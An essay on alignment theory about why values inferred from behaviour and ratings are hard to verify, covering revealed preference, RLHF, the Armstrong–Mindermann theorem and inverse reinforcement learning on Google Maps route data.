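# The limits of verifying human values inferred from behaviour and reported preferences

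## What it would mean to check a person's inferred values

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want, mostly from what they do and what they say when asked, so that nobody has to write it all down. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah gives the usual motive, which is that designers are unlikely to write down a good goal just by thinking hard, and even small errors in a written goal can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at narrowing down hypotheses from data. We can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but it is much less clear what independent fact, or ground truth, we could check an inference about someone's values against.

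A man tells the assistant on his phone that he wants to read more, then watches videos night after night. The assistant controls small things, such as which app opens first and whether the next episode starts automatically. To set them in his interest, it needs some view of what he wants. One engineer reads the log and concludes that he wants videos. Another goes by what he told the assistant and concludes that he wants to read and keeps lapsing. Checking his inferred values would mean finding evidence that shows whether either engineer is right.

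### Choice, preference, feeling and welfare

Part of the trouble is that "what he wants" can mean several things. It can mean his choice, which was the act of pressing play. It can mean his preference, a ranking that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It can also mean what he feels while watching, which may be pleasure or boredom. Or it can mean his welfare, what is good for him, which might be the book or eight hours of sleep. Some philosophers identify welfare with material conditions, others with the satisfaction of wishes or with a mental state such as happiness.

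Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one option, liking that option more, or judging it better all things considered. A man may be disposed to choose videos over reading, and like them more at eleven at night, but still judge without contradiction that reading is the better use of his evening. The output "he prefers videos" is therefore of little use to a system's designers until they specify which meaning they intended.

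Economists have a well-developed method for inferring people's preferences from their choices. They call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. He proposed to define preference by choice and to drop mental states from the theory, which leaves only the consistency of the choices to test. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks x when y is available should not, on another occasion, pick y when x is available.

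Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that this uses the word "preference" in two senses. *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) summarises him as saying that the preference a choice reveals need not be one whose satisfaction makes the person better off. One reason is that people sometimes act on a promise or a duty even when doing so makes them worse off, which Sen calls commitment. Consistent choices don't show that satisfying the revealed preference benefits the person either, since someone could consistently choose whatever he hates most.

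Inconsistent choices aren't always a sign of error. In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani retells Sen's example of a guest who would happily take an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one because taking it would look greedy. The guest's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but they are sensible. To see that, an observer has to know that the guest doesn't want to seem greedy, which a record of apples taken and left doesn't show.

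Defenders of revealed preference reply that the modern version of their theory does not deny that people have motives, so Sen's arguments do not undermine it. Hédoin (2016) calls this version neo-Samuelsonian in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. The reply is reasonable for an economist who wants to predict how demand responds to a price. It helps much less when a machine will act on a person's behalf, because the machine's designers need to know whether the person would want more of what they chose.

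The obvious way to check values inferred from a person's behaviour is to ask him. A reported preference is one that a person states, by rating, ranking, answering a question or explaining himself. Reports can cover more than choices do, because people can rank things they will never get to choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret an answer. It may be one more piece of behaviour, like pressing play on a video, or an introspective report from someone with privileged access to his own mind. If a person says "I want to read more", the first interpretation adds his statement to the record of his behaviour, while the second allows it to override that record. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as wanting or erring that observation alone cannot supply.

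### From a viewing log to a reward function

In machine learning, a policy is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation. A person's policy would cover what they do when tired, when rested, on a train, and when their phone is in another room. A reward function is a numerical score for outcomes or actions, which researchers use to represent what an agent wants. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including every bias and mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

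Suppose the log for a month shows 27 nights of videos and 3 of reading. Under Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of human choice in this work, people pick better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the value of the option to the person and β measures how reliably he picks the better one. Odds of 27 to 3 are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so β times the difference in value must be about 2.2. Videos are therefore worth 2.2 points more than books to him if β is 1, and 4.4 points more if β is one half. A longer log would give more precise odds but could not show which value of β is right, because the two settings are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same data. The size of the man's preference is therefore not identifiable from this kind of data. Its direction seems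 more certain, but only because the model includes the assumption that he tends to choose what he values, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the opposite tendency.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from ratings instead. It trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Say the assistant drafts two messages for nine in the evening, one announcing a new episode and one mentioning that he is forty pages from the end of his novel, and asks him which is better. Over 30 such pairs he picks the novel 27 times. The same formula now puts books 2.2 points ahead, and training pushes the assistant towards reminders about books. So one man and one model of choice have produced two reward functions with opposite signs, and the arithmetic is correct in both. (The ratings may not hold still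 either, since people can score the same answer differently on different days.)

How much this matters depends on what the system is for. If it only has to imitate the man, the log is the right standard and the system should queue up a video. Ambitious value learning, Shah's subject, aims to find a function that captures what people care about, so that a machine that pursues it more capably than they can will leave them better off than they could make themselves. The machine is supposed to act differently from people wherever they make mistakes, so it needs a good model of those mistakes, as Shah says in the discussion under the essay.

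### What could count as a check

The most familiar test is prediction. The engineers hide the last week of the log, have the system predict it, and count the correct predictions. If the system does badly, its model of the man is wrong somewhere. Accurate predictions show that the system has captured part of his policy, which is useful, but they may not identify what he values, because "he wants videos" and "he wants to read and lapses when tired" both predict a video tonight.

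His own report is evidence about that difference, provided he knows the answer before anyone asks. Some psychologists doubt that people usually do. They hold that people construct overall preferences when asked, and that the framing of the question influences the result. If so, the man could give a different answer in a second interview with different wording, without having lied or changed his mind.

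One can also consult more observers. If his wife, an old friend and a second AI system all conclude that he really wants to read, the conclusion doesn't depend on one observer's quirks. It may still depend on an assumption they all share, such as that people who watch videos every night must regret it. Agreement is good evidence when the observers could easily have gone wrong in different ways.

Endorsement on reflection is a more demanding standard. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes ideally considered preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Sen has a related idea, a ranking of one's own preference rankings, by which the man could say that he would rather be someone who preferred books. This comes close to what most people mean by getting someone's values right. But nobody has deliberated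 with full information, and there seems to be no easy way to work out from a person's present preferences what they would prefer if they had. A system can usefully show the man its conclusion when he is calm and ask whether he accepts it, but his answer would fall far short of Arneson's standard.

Lastly, the engineers can intervene by switching off automatic playback for a month. If he reads on twenty nights, then automatic playback was causing much of the watching, which the engineers could not have established from the old log. The change may have freed him from a habit he disliked, or it may have made something he enjoys slightly more trouble than it was worth. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, so someone still has to decide which of the two conditions counts as the undistorted one.

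### Missing evidence, or nothing to find

A check on a person's inferred values can fall short for two reasons. There may be a fact about what the person wants that the data don't determine, in which case other data or a better-justified assumption might settle it. It may also be that no such fact exists, and then recording more of their behaviour won't help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways a set of preferences can be incomplete. Some gaps have exactly one resolution. The man has never compared two novels, but if he read a chapter of each, he would find that he prefers the second, and any other way of comparing them would lead him to the same preference. Other gaps have several possible resolutions, and it is undetermined which one he would reach. Still others have none, typically because the options differ in ways he cannot weigh against each other. A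 system inferring his values is merely short of evidence only when the gap has a single resolution.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a gap in a person's preferences that may have no resolution. The person must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a materially secure one without political freedom. They may prefer neither option and yet not regard the two as equal. If the options were tied, adding a small sum of money to one should settle the choice, but it will often leave the person as undecided as before. An ordinary reward function gives each option one number, so it can represent only a preference or a tie, and either would misrepresent this person. The person will still go or stay, and an observer who infers preferences from choices will then record a preference the person never had.

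A more general doubt is whether preferences are anything more than descriptions of behaviour. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourism, the view that preferences are only constructs that re-describe what people do, from mentalism, which they defend and which holds that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with unobservables in physics such as electrons. For a behaviourist, the man has no preferences beyond his log and his answers, so the only test of a system is how well it predicts them. A mentalist can say that the system predicted every evening correctly and still misunderstood him. Guala rejects both views and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many different underlying causes. On that account, there is a fact for the system to get right about what the man would do if he believed various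 things, but it need not correspond to any one state in his head.

The same dispute appears in the comments on Shah's essay. Shah suggests a fairly simple answer to critics who deny that people have a "true utility function", which is to rank all the possible courses of action, take the best, and find a function for which it is optimal. A commenter objects that "best" is itself a normative word, and that nobody has said how to measure it. The participants also largely agree that the life goals a person settles on could depend on which convincing moral argument they hear first. This seems to me harder to answer than the objection to "best".

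If the values a person endorses on reflection depend on the order in which they consider the arguments, then reflection could lead them to any of several sets of values, and their present values do not determine which set is theirs.

### What alignment researchers take values to be

Researchers often do not define the values they are trying to infer. IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, writes that most AI systems in large-scale use rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences also matches their values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at how far the research literature examines that assumption. They started from four much-cited papers on training language models and other agents with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat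 values as a central concern. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treat values as measurable, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. Only 29 report how many people supplied the ratings.

The search began with papers on human feedback, which tend to be about preferences, so the 82% describes that line of work better than it describes the whole field. The coding also required judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so the answers to the second question are close to useless. The main result would still hold despite considerable error, and it matters for checking because a paper that doesn't define values gives no standard for deciding whether inferred values are wrong.

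Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. They challenge four claims that they call "preferentist": that people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them in a particular context from reasons and from richer concepts such as health, honesty or beauty. A ranking of books over videos leaves out why the man ranks them that way, so a system has little basis for inferring how he would rank something new, like an audiobook. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, which makes it unclear which of them a general-purpose assistant should match.

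Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning a system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This would make part of the checking easier, because people can write such standards down and debate them in public, and an auditor can compare a system's conduct with the text. But the system would still need to understand the person, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. A good assistant to the man with the unread novel would still have to estimate what he wants when deciding whether to start the next episode.

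## A complete record of behaviour that fits opposite values

People usually infer values from a small sample of behaviour, which can lead to wrong inferences. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set up a thought experiment in which the record is complete. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this version remained wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the same situation and proved that the complete table fits every possible set of values.

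A woman eats cake rather than salad every evening. The table records these dinners, and also what she would order if cake cost twice as much, whether she would stop eating it if her doctor warned her, and what she would answer if a friend asked whether she was happy with her diet. It therefore already includes her own reports and her responses to any experiment, so the observer can predict her perfectly.

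### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and p(R) is the policy that the planner produces from those scores. A pair is compatible with the woman's policy π if p(R) = π. The observer wants to find R but knows only π, which p and R produce together.

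Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

One can therefore pick any values for the woman, such as a love of salad or a wish to be ill, and some planner will map them to eating cake every evening. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, there is a reward function from which it does so. Her behaviour rules out the planners that could never have produced it, but no reward functions.

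This ambiguity differs from a more familiar one, which remains even if the observer knows how the person's choices depend on her rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that two reward functions can have the same best policy, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a policy isn't enough to determine someone's rewards, beliefs and patience together. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove much of the familiar ambiguity. More environments can't help here, because the table already covers all of them.

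### Five readings of one dinner

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. One combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever reward function it is given. On this reading, the woman eats cake without wanting anything.

Another uses the greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 to whatever the woman does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Cake therefore scores 1 and salad 0, so the greedy planner picks cake. On this interpretation, the woman wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.

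The last degenerate pair reverses both the planner and the reward function. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is −R_π. Cake scores −1 and salad scores 0, so she again eats cake. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel.

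Most people would instead say that she enjoys cake, also cares about her health, and gives too much weight to tonight. Suppose cake is worth 0.6 in pleasure tonight and nothing later, while salad is worth 0.2 tonight and 0.5 in better health later. Salad is the better dinner, at 0.7 against 0.6. But if her planner counts later benefits at half their value, salad looks worth only 0.45 when she chooses, so she takes the cake. This present-biased reading also has an exact negative, which is a fifth candidate.

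| Reading | Cake | Salad | How she chooses | What a machine maximising her reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Cake, whatever the rewards | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Highest immediate reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Lowest immediate reward | Salad |
| Present-biased | 0.6 | 0.7 | Highest total, with later benefits halved | Salad |
| Present-biased, negated | −0.6 | −0.7 | Lowest total on the negated scores, with later effects halved | Cake |

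All five readings predict cake tomorrow, so a machine that only forecasts her dinners can use any of them, but a machine that acts for her can't use just any of them. The anti-greedy and present-biased readings both favour salad tonight, but they would differ on almost everything else she does. The negated reading is worse than the table suggests, because if going without dinner scores 0, a machine that maximises −R would leave her without dinner.

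Christiano calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair" because the choice of planner determines what the machine should do differently from her.

### What a wrong reading could cost

A machine choosing the woman's dinners without knowing R could try to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann measure her loss as regret, the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the machine's policy collects, both scored by her true reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, which studies robots whose reward signal may be false.

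Suppose a machine serves a woman cake or salad at each of ten dinners, and her behaviour fits two readings: cake is worth 1 to her and salad 0, or the reverse. If the machine serves cake on k evenings, its regret is 10 − k if she wants cake and k if she wants salad. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Alternating cake and salad keeps the worst case to 5, while acting on one reading and serving cake every night risks a regret of 10, the most any policy could have.

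The general proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which every reward r, between 0 and 1, becomes 1 − r. Everitt and colleagues allow the reward signal to be false in any way, so both worlds can send the robot identical signals, and it then acts the same in both. Suppose the robot collects a total reward of G over t steps in the world with the largest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. Its regret there is M − G. In the mirror world, the best total is t − m and the robot collects t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so the larger is at least half of that. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot gets a full reward reading for standing in the shower. It can't tell whether the false reading is that one or the one it gets from baking cakes.

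The bound concerns the worst case, and it doesn't show how likely that case is. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result for personal archives. If two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on the archive alone is wrong at least half the time in one of them, because it chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds and the two probabilities can't sum to more than one. Reliable declarations from the person, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible could resolve the ambiguity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the record already includes the woman's declarations and her response to every intervention, but it provides no reason to treat a declaration as reliable. Such a reason would amount to a restriction on the possible worlds.

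### Whether the simplest reading is the right one

When several theories fit all the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong writes that he initially thought a formal version of it might help. He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A sequence of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

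These lengths depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the present-biased reading and every other reading takes millions of characters. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. For their own purpose, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, never adds more than c to the length of the shortest program. These conversions require only simple operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, searching for the highest-scoring action, or adding a minus sign, which ordinary languages can do in a few lines.

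The proof starts with the simplest compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into each of the three degenerate pairs. So none of them can be more than c longer than the simplest pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The same conversion turns (p, R) into (−p, −R) and back, so neither is more than c longer than the other.

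How much this establishes depends on c, and Armstrong and Mindermann require only that it be intuitively low. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a gap of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Two pairs can therefore count as comparable in complexity and still differ greatly in probability. The machine-learning conference NIPS 2018 accepted the paper and published the reviews of an earlier version. One reviewer complained that the corresponding constant in that version had no upper bound and could be large. The same reviewer pointed out that the no-free-lunch result was already in the work by Everitt and colleagues, and considered the simplicity argument the new contribution.

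The proofs also don't rule out that the present-biased reading is the simplest of all, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this. They conjecture that a pair matching human judgements of rationality is not close to minimal in complexity, and they give three reasons.

One reason is that human biases are so detailed. They mention an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to include how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes, so choosing one interpretation adds information about the interpreter. Finally, philosophers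 and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

The detail of human bias supports the conjecture less than it seems to. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the woman's policy π is complex too, because a human brain produces it and it already includes the effects of her biases. For the conjecture to hold, the sensible pair must contain a good deal that no short program could extract from π. There is a reasonable case that it does. The present-biased reading implies how far she falls short of her own good in every situation she could face, whereas the degenerate readings give her the same shortfall everywhere and so contain almost no information about it. Unless some short program can recover those shortfalls from her behaviour, the sensible reading must be longer. Nobody has proved that no such program exists, and a long failure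 to find one is only moderate evidence. The NIPS reviewer at first called the corresponding assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the reply to the review.

The comparison between a reading and its negative doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the present-biased reading were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be only a pair of minus signs longer. In most languages, a search for short programs would probably reach the version without the extra minus signs first. But a convention of notation would then determine which of two opposite sets of values we attribute to the woman, because her behaviour fits both equally well.

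Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, and the indifferent planner does well on those because it takes barely longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could meet that requirement by treating the woman as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, which puts some of the complexity in each part. Rohin Shah is more cautious in his introduction to Armstrong's essay. He finds the proof suggestive, but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to machine-learning engineers' methods for keeping models simple.

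### Premises that behaviour cannot supply

Simplicity is too weak a premise, so the observer needs normative assumptions. For Armstrong and Mindermann, these are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's argument that no statement of what is the case implies what ought to be. In statistical terms, to calculate how probable the woman's behaviour is if she has reward function R, the observer must average over all the planners she might have, weighting each by a probability that her behaviour doesn't provide.

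Small differences in these premises can reverse the conclusion about her dinner. If people tend to overweight the present, she may well want salad, but if they choose what they value apart from random slips, she wants cake. Current systems typically assume something close to the second premise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how RLHF normally uses one fixed number for how reliably raters pick the better answer, which treats their mistakes as uniform noise rather than systematic bias. It proposes letting that number vary with context, so that ratings likely to be biased count for less. That seems an improvement, but someone still has to decide which contexts bias people.

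*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes only that a person is a no-regret learner can infer which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing more about the structure of her preferences. A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. If the observer makes the stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality, the observer can also bound the error in the estimated reward function. Even the weaker assumption rules out the interpretation that the woman hates everything she does.

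An alternative is to learn people's biases and goals together. Filan (2020) interviewed Shah about an attempt to do this, but as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, that line of work also relies on assumptions, such as that people's planners are close to noisily rational. Despite their result, they hope that a few minimal assumptions about planner and reward, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

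### Looking inside her head

The theorem concerns policies, and different mechanisms can produce the same policy. An appendix to the paper gives an example in which the mechanism seems to matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and call because she expects to win, or she may want Bob himself and call because she expects to lose and flatter him. If her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob. An observer could therefore infer her motive from the algorithm but not from the call alone, provided that variables with names like "probability of winning" mean what they seem to mean.

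In the essay that Shah introduces, Armstrong argues that even a complete description of an agent's algorithm doesn't settle what the agent wants. His example is a machine whose entire algorithm is to start by repeatedly pressing the first of two buttons, and to change buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. Perhaps the machine values the first button and the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it values the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may simply change which button it enjoys. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong made the same point with a diagram of an agent in which observations feed into knowledge and preferences, which together produce actions. Without the labels, "knowledge" and "preferences" can swap places and the diagram still works.

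Nobody has turned these examples into a theorem as general as the one about policies. The button machine is also so simple that it may have no preferences to find, whereas a human brain has memories, plans and feelings that might constrain the labels much more. Daniel Filan suggested something like this after the talk, when he asked whether a preference should mean more than anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that it should. He said that each assumption about structure rules out a great many possibilities, but that the ones he had used so far were not nearly enough. A scan of the woman's brain might show which circuit responds to cake and moves her hand towards the plate, but we would still need some theory of what desires do to decide whether to call that circuit a desire or a compulsion.

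### Whether anyone would believe the degenerate readings

Nobody seriously thinks that the woman wants nothing, or that at every meal of her life she has tried and failed to avoid what she ate. One commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that ordinary examples rule out such readings. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he rejected any reading on which he wanted to be stabbed. He was right to reject it, but the sandwich wasn't evidence against it, since every compatible reading predicted the sandwich. He was relying on his certainty that he didn't want to be stabbed, which is a normative assumption, if an extremely safe one. Armstrong replied that each such judgement removes only a little from a huge space of readings, so an engineer who adds enough of them will have written in the right answer by hand.

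Another commenter, writing under Armstrong's *Is my result wrong*, compared values to computer files, which don't appear in a complete physical description of the machine either. The same style of proof would show that computers have no files. He proposed a rough bridging premise that people's actions serve their values better than most of the alternatives would. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy readings. It keeps the greedy reading, and also the present-biased one if cake serves the woman's values better than most other things she might have eaten. The premise therefore removes most of the absurd readings but doesn't settle the machine's choice between cake and salad.

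Readings that people do believe cause more serious trouble. A commenter on another of Armstrong's essays, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, imagines a person who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. One theory is that they would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. Another is that they want heroin, would discover this if they tried it, and are mistaken to abstain. Each theory combines a set of desires with an account of human error, and both can predict the same behaviour. The heroin theory sounds perverse, but it has the same form as a parent's claim that a child will like something once he tries it.

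The rival readings of the woman's behaviour are closer together. Perhaps she wants to eat well but lapses every evening, or perhaps she wants the cake and her error is the guilt she has picked up from other people. Her remark "I really should eat better" is a sincere report on the first reading and a phrase she has learned to say on the second. A machine that accepted the first would keep cake out of the house, and one that accepted the second would leave her dinner alone. The theorem guarantees that both readings can fit her behaviour, but it doesn't show how many serious rivals would remain under good assumptions about people.

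In the same essay Armstrong explains why ties between theories that fit the evidence equally well matter more here than in physics. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but a physicist would get the same results with either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that maximises one may do great harm by the standard of the other.

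In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong still describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". If Alice went on playing poker for years, her friends would find out whether she wanted money or Bob, because they would interpret her confessions and flirting using assumptions that people largely share. (Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to assume that a stranger is mostly right, is one such assumption.) Armstrong proposes to extract the assumptions that people already use to interpret each other and build them into the machine. A commenter objected that these assumptions are just as unidentifiable as the values. Armstrong conceded that extracting them would be no easier than extracting the values, but denied that either task was insoluble.

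Armstrong's solution is to define preferences by people's mental models instead of their behaviour. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and he treats those labelled models as the raw material of preference. The commenter called this usefully specific, but predicted that most neuroscientists would deny that anyone could find such models in a brain within ten years. Armstrong admitted he might have been "a bit glib" about the neuroscience. For now the practical half of his slogan depends on ordinary human judgement, as he shows with a clickbait filter. Programmers gather examples of clickbait and adjust the filter until its results look right to them, which builds in their own view of which articles people click on without really wanting to read. This works as far as programmers and readers agree, and Armstrong expects it to fail in situations unlike those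 they know.

Armstrong also suggests that human values don't exist in the world as something a machine could learn, although the ways people model one another's values do. The theorem doesn't require this view, so someone who thinks the woman has a definite preference hidden from every observer can still accept the proof. But if he is right, and her friends would disagree about the cake even after seeing the whole table, they may not have missed any further fact about what she wants, because there may be none.

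## Route choices and the preferences behind them

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when nobody knows how a person turns wants into actions. Engineers usually start by assuming that people are rational apart from some random noise, which lets them infer much more from choices. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* to infer drivers' preferences from 110 million trips. They believed theirs was the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real setting.

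Their system divides the world's roads into about 200 million segments and assigns a reward to each move from one segment to the next. The rewards are all zero or negative, so they act as penalties, and the system recommends the route with the highest total. The rewards depend on predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and similar features. The system also has a separate adjustable value for every connection in the network, which brings the number of adjustable values to 360 million. Training adjusts these values until the highest-scoring routes resemble the ones people drove.

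### What a matching route confirms

The researchers trained the system on trips from some dates and tested it on trips from others. They counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. An older method, which picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The new system matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in a smaller set of cities, matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%. The researchers call this an improvement in route quality, but a match shows only that the driver took the route, and nobody asked drivers which route they would have preferred.

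An average car trip in the data crosses about a hundred road segments, so matching half of all trips exactly is impressive. It is good evidence that the system has captured much of the drivers' policy, but weaker evidence about what they want. If a driver misses her exit, the trip counts against the system even if it recommended the route she meant to take. The researchers discarded trips with loops or unusual length to reduce such noise, but this also excludes people who drove in loops for pleasure. All the trips were recorded with navigation running, and some drivers were presumably following Google's own suggestions.

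Some of the fitted rewards clearly aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so training added a large positive reward to the gated segment. That reward corrects an error in the map, and it improves the score just as a real preference for the road would.

The score is also nearly the same for models that make different assumptions about how drivers plan. One assumes that drivers look at the best route after each turn, and another that they weigh every route. A third assumes that they weigh every route for a limited distance and consider only the best one beyond it. In the nine test cities, with the same kind of reward function, these models matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of car trips. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same routes,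 and that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

### What noisy choices reveal

Economists have worked on the same inference since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, shows that the standard models in the two fields lead to the same formula. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, and let Q(s, a) be that reward plus the value of everything that follows:

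Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the value of being in it, and E averages over the situations the action might lead to. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing a is

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. This is the Boltzmann rule from the viewing log, with the reliability setting β fixed at 1, extended to choices that have later consequences.

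Economists and machine learning researchers explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that the driver always takes the option that is best for her, but that the observer can't see all of her reasons, such as a traffic report on the radio. Machine learning researchers more often attribute the randomness to error or to a built-in preference for varied choices. Both use the same formula, so choices alone can't show whether a driver who took her less usual road made a mistake.

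Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities cancels the sum:

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Choices therefore determine only the differences in value between options. Suppose a woman driving into town each morning can take the coast road to the harbour car park or the inland road to the station car park. She takes the coast road 73% of the time. The ratio of 73 to 27 is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1, so the coast option is worth about 1 more to her than the inland option. That extra value might come from the view along the coast road or from a preference for parking at the harbour. Her choices fit either explanation, or any mixture of the two.

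The noise helps the observer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 for an agent who always takes the best action. A reward of zero everywhere is then consistent with anything she does, because every action is tied for best, so they looked for a reward that makes the observed behaviour score as far above the alternatives as possible. Under the softmax rule, however, a reward of zero everywhere predicts an even split at the fork, so the 73% rules it out.

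### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

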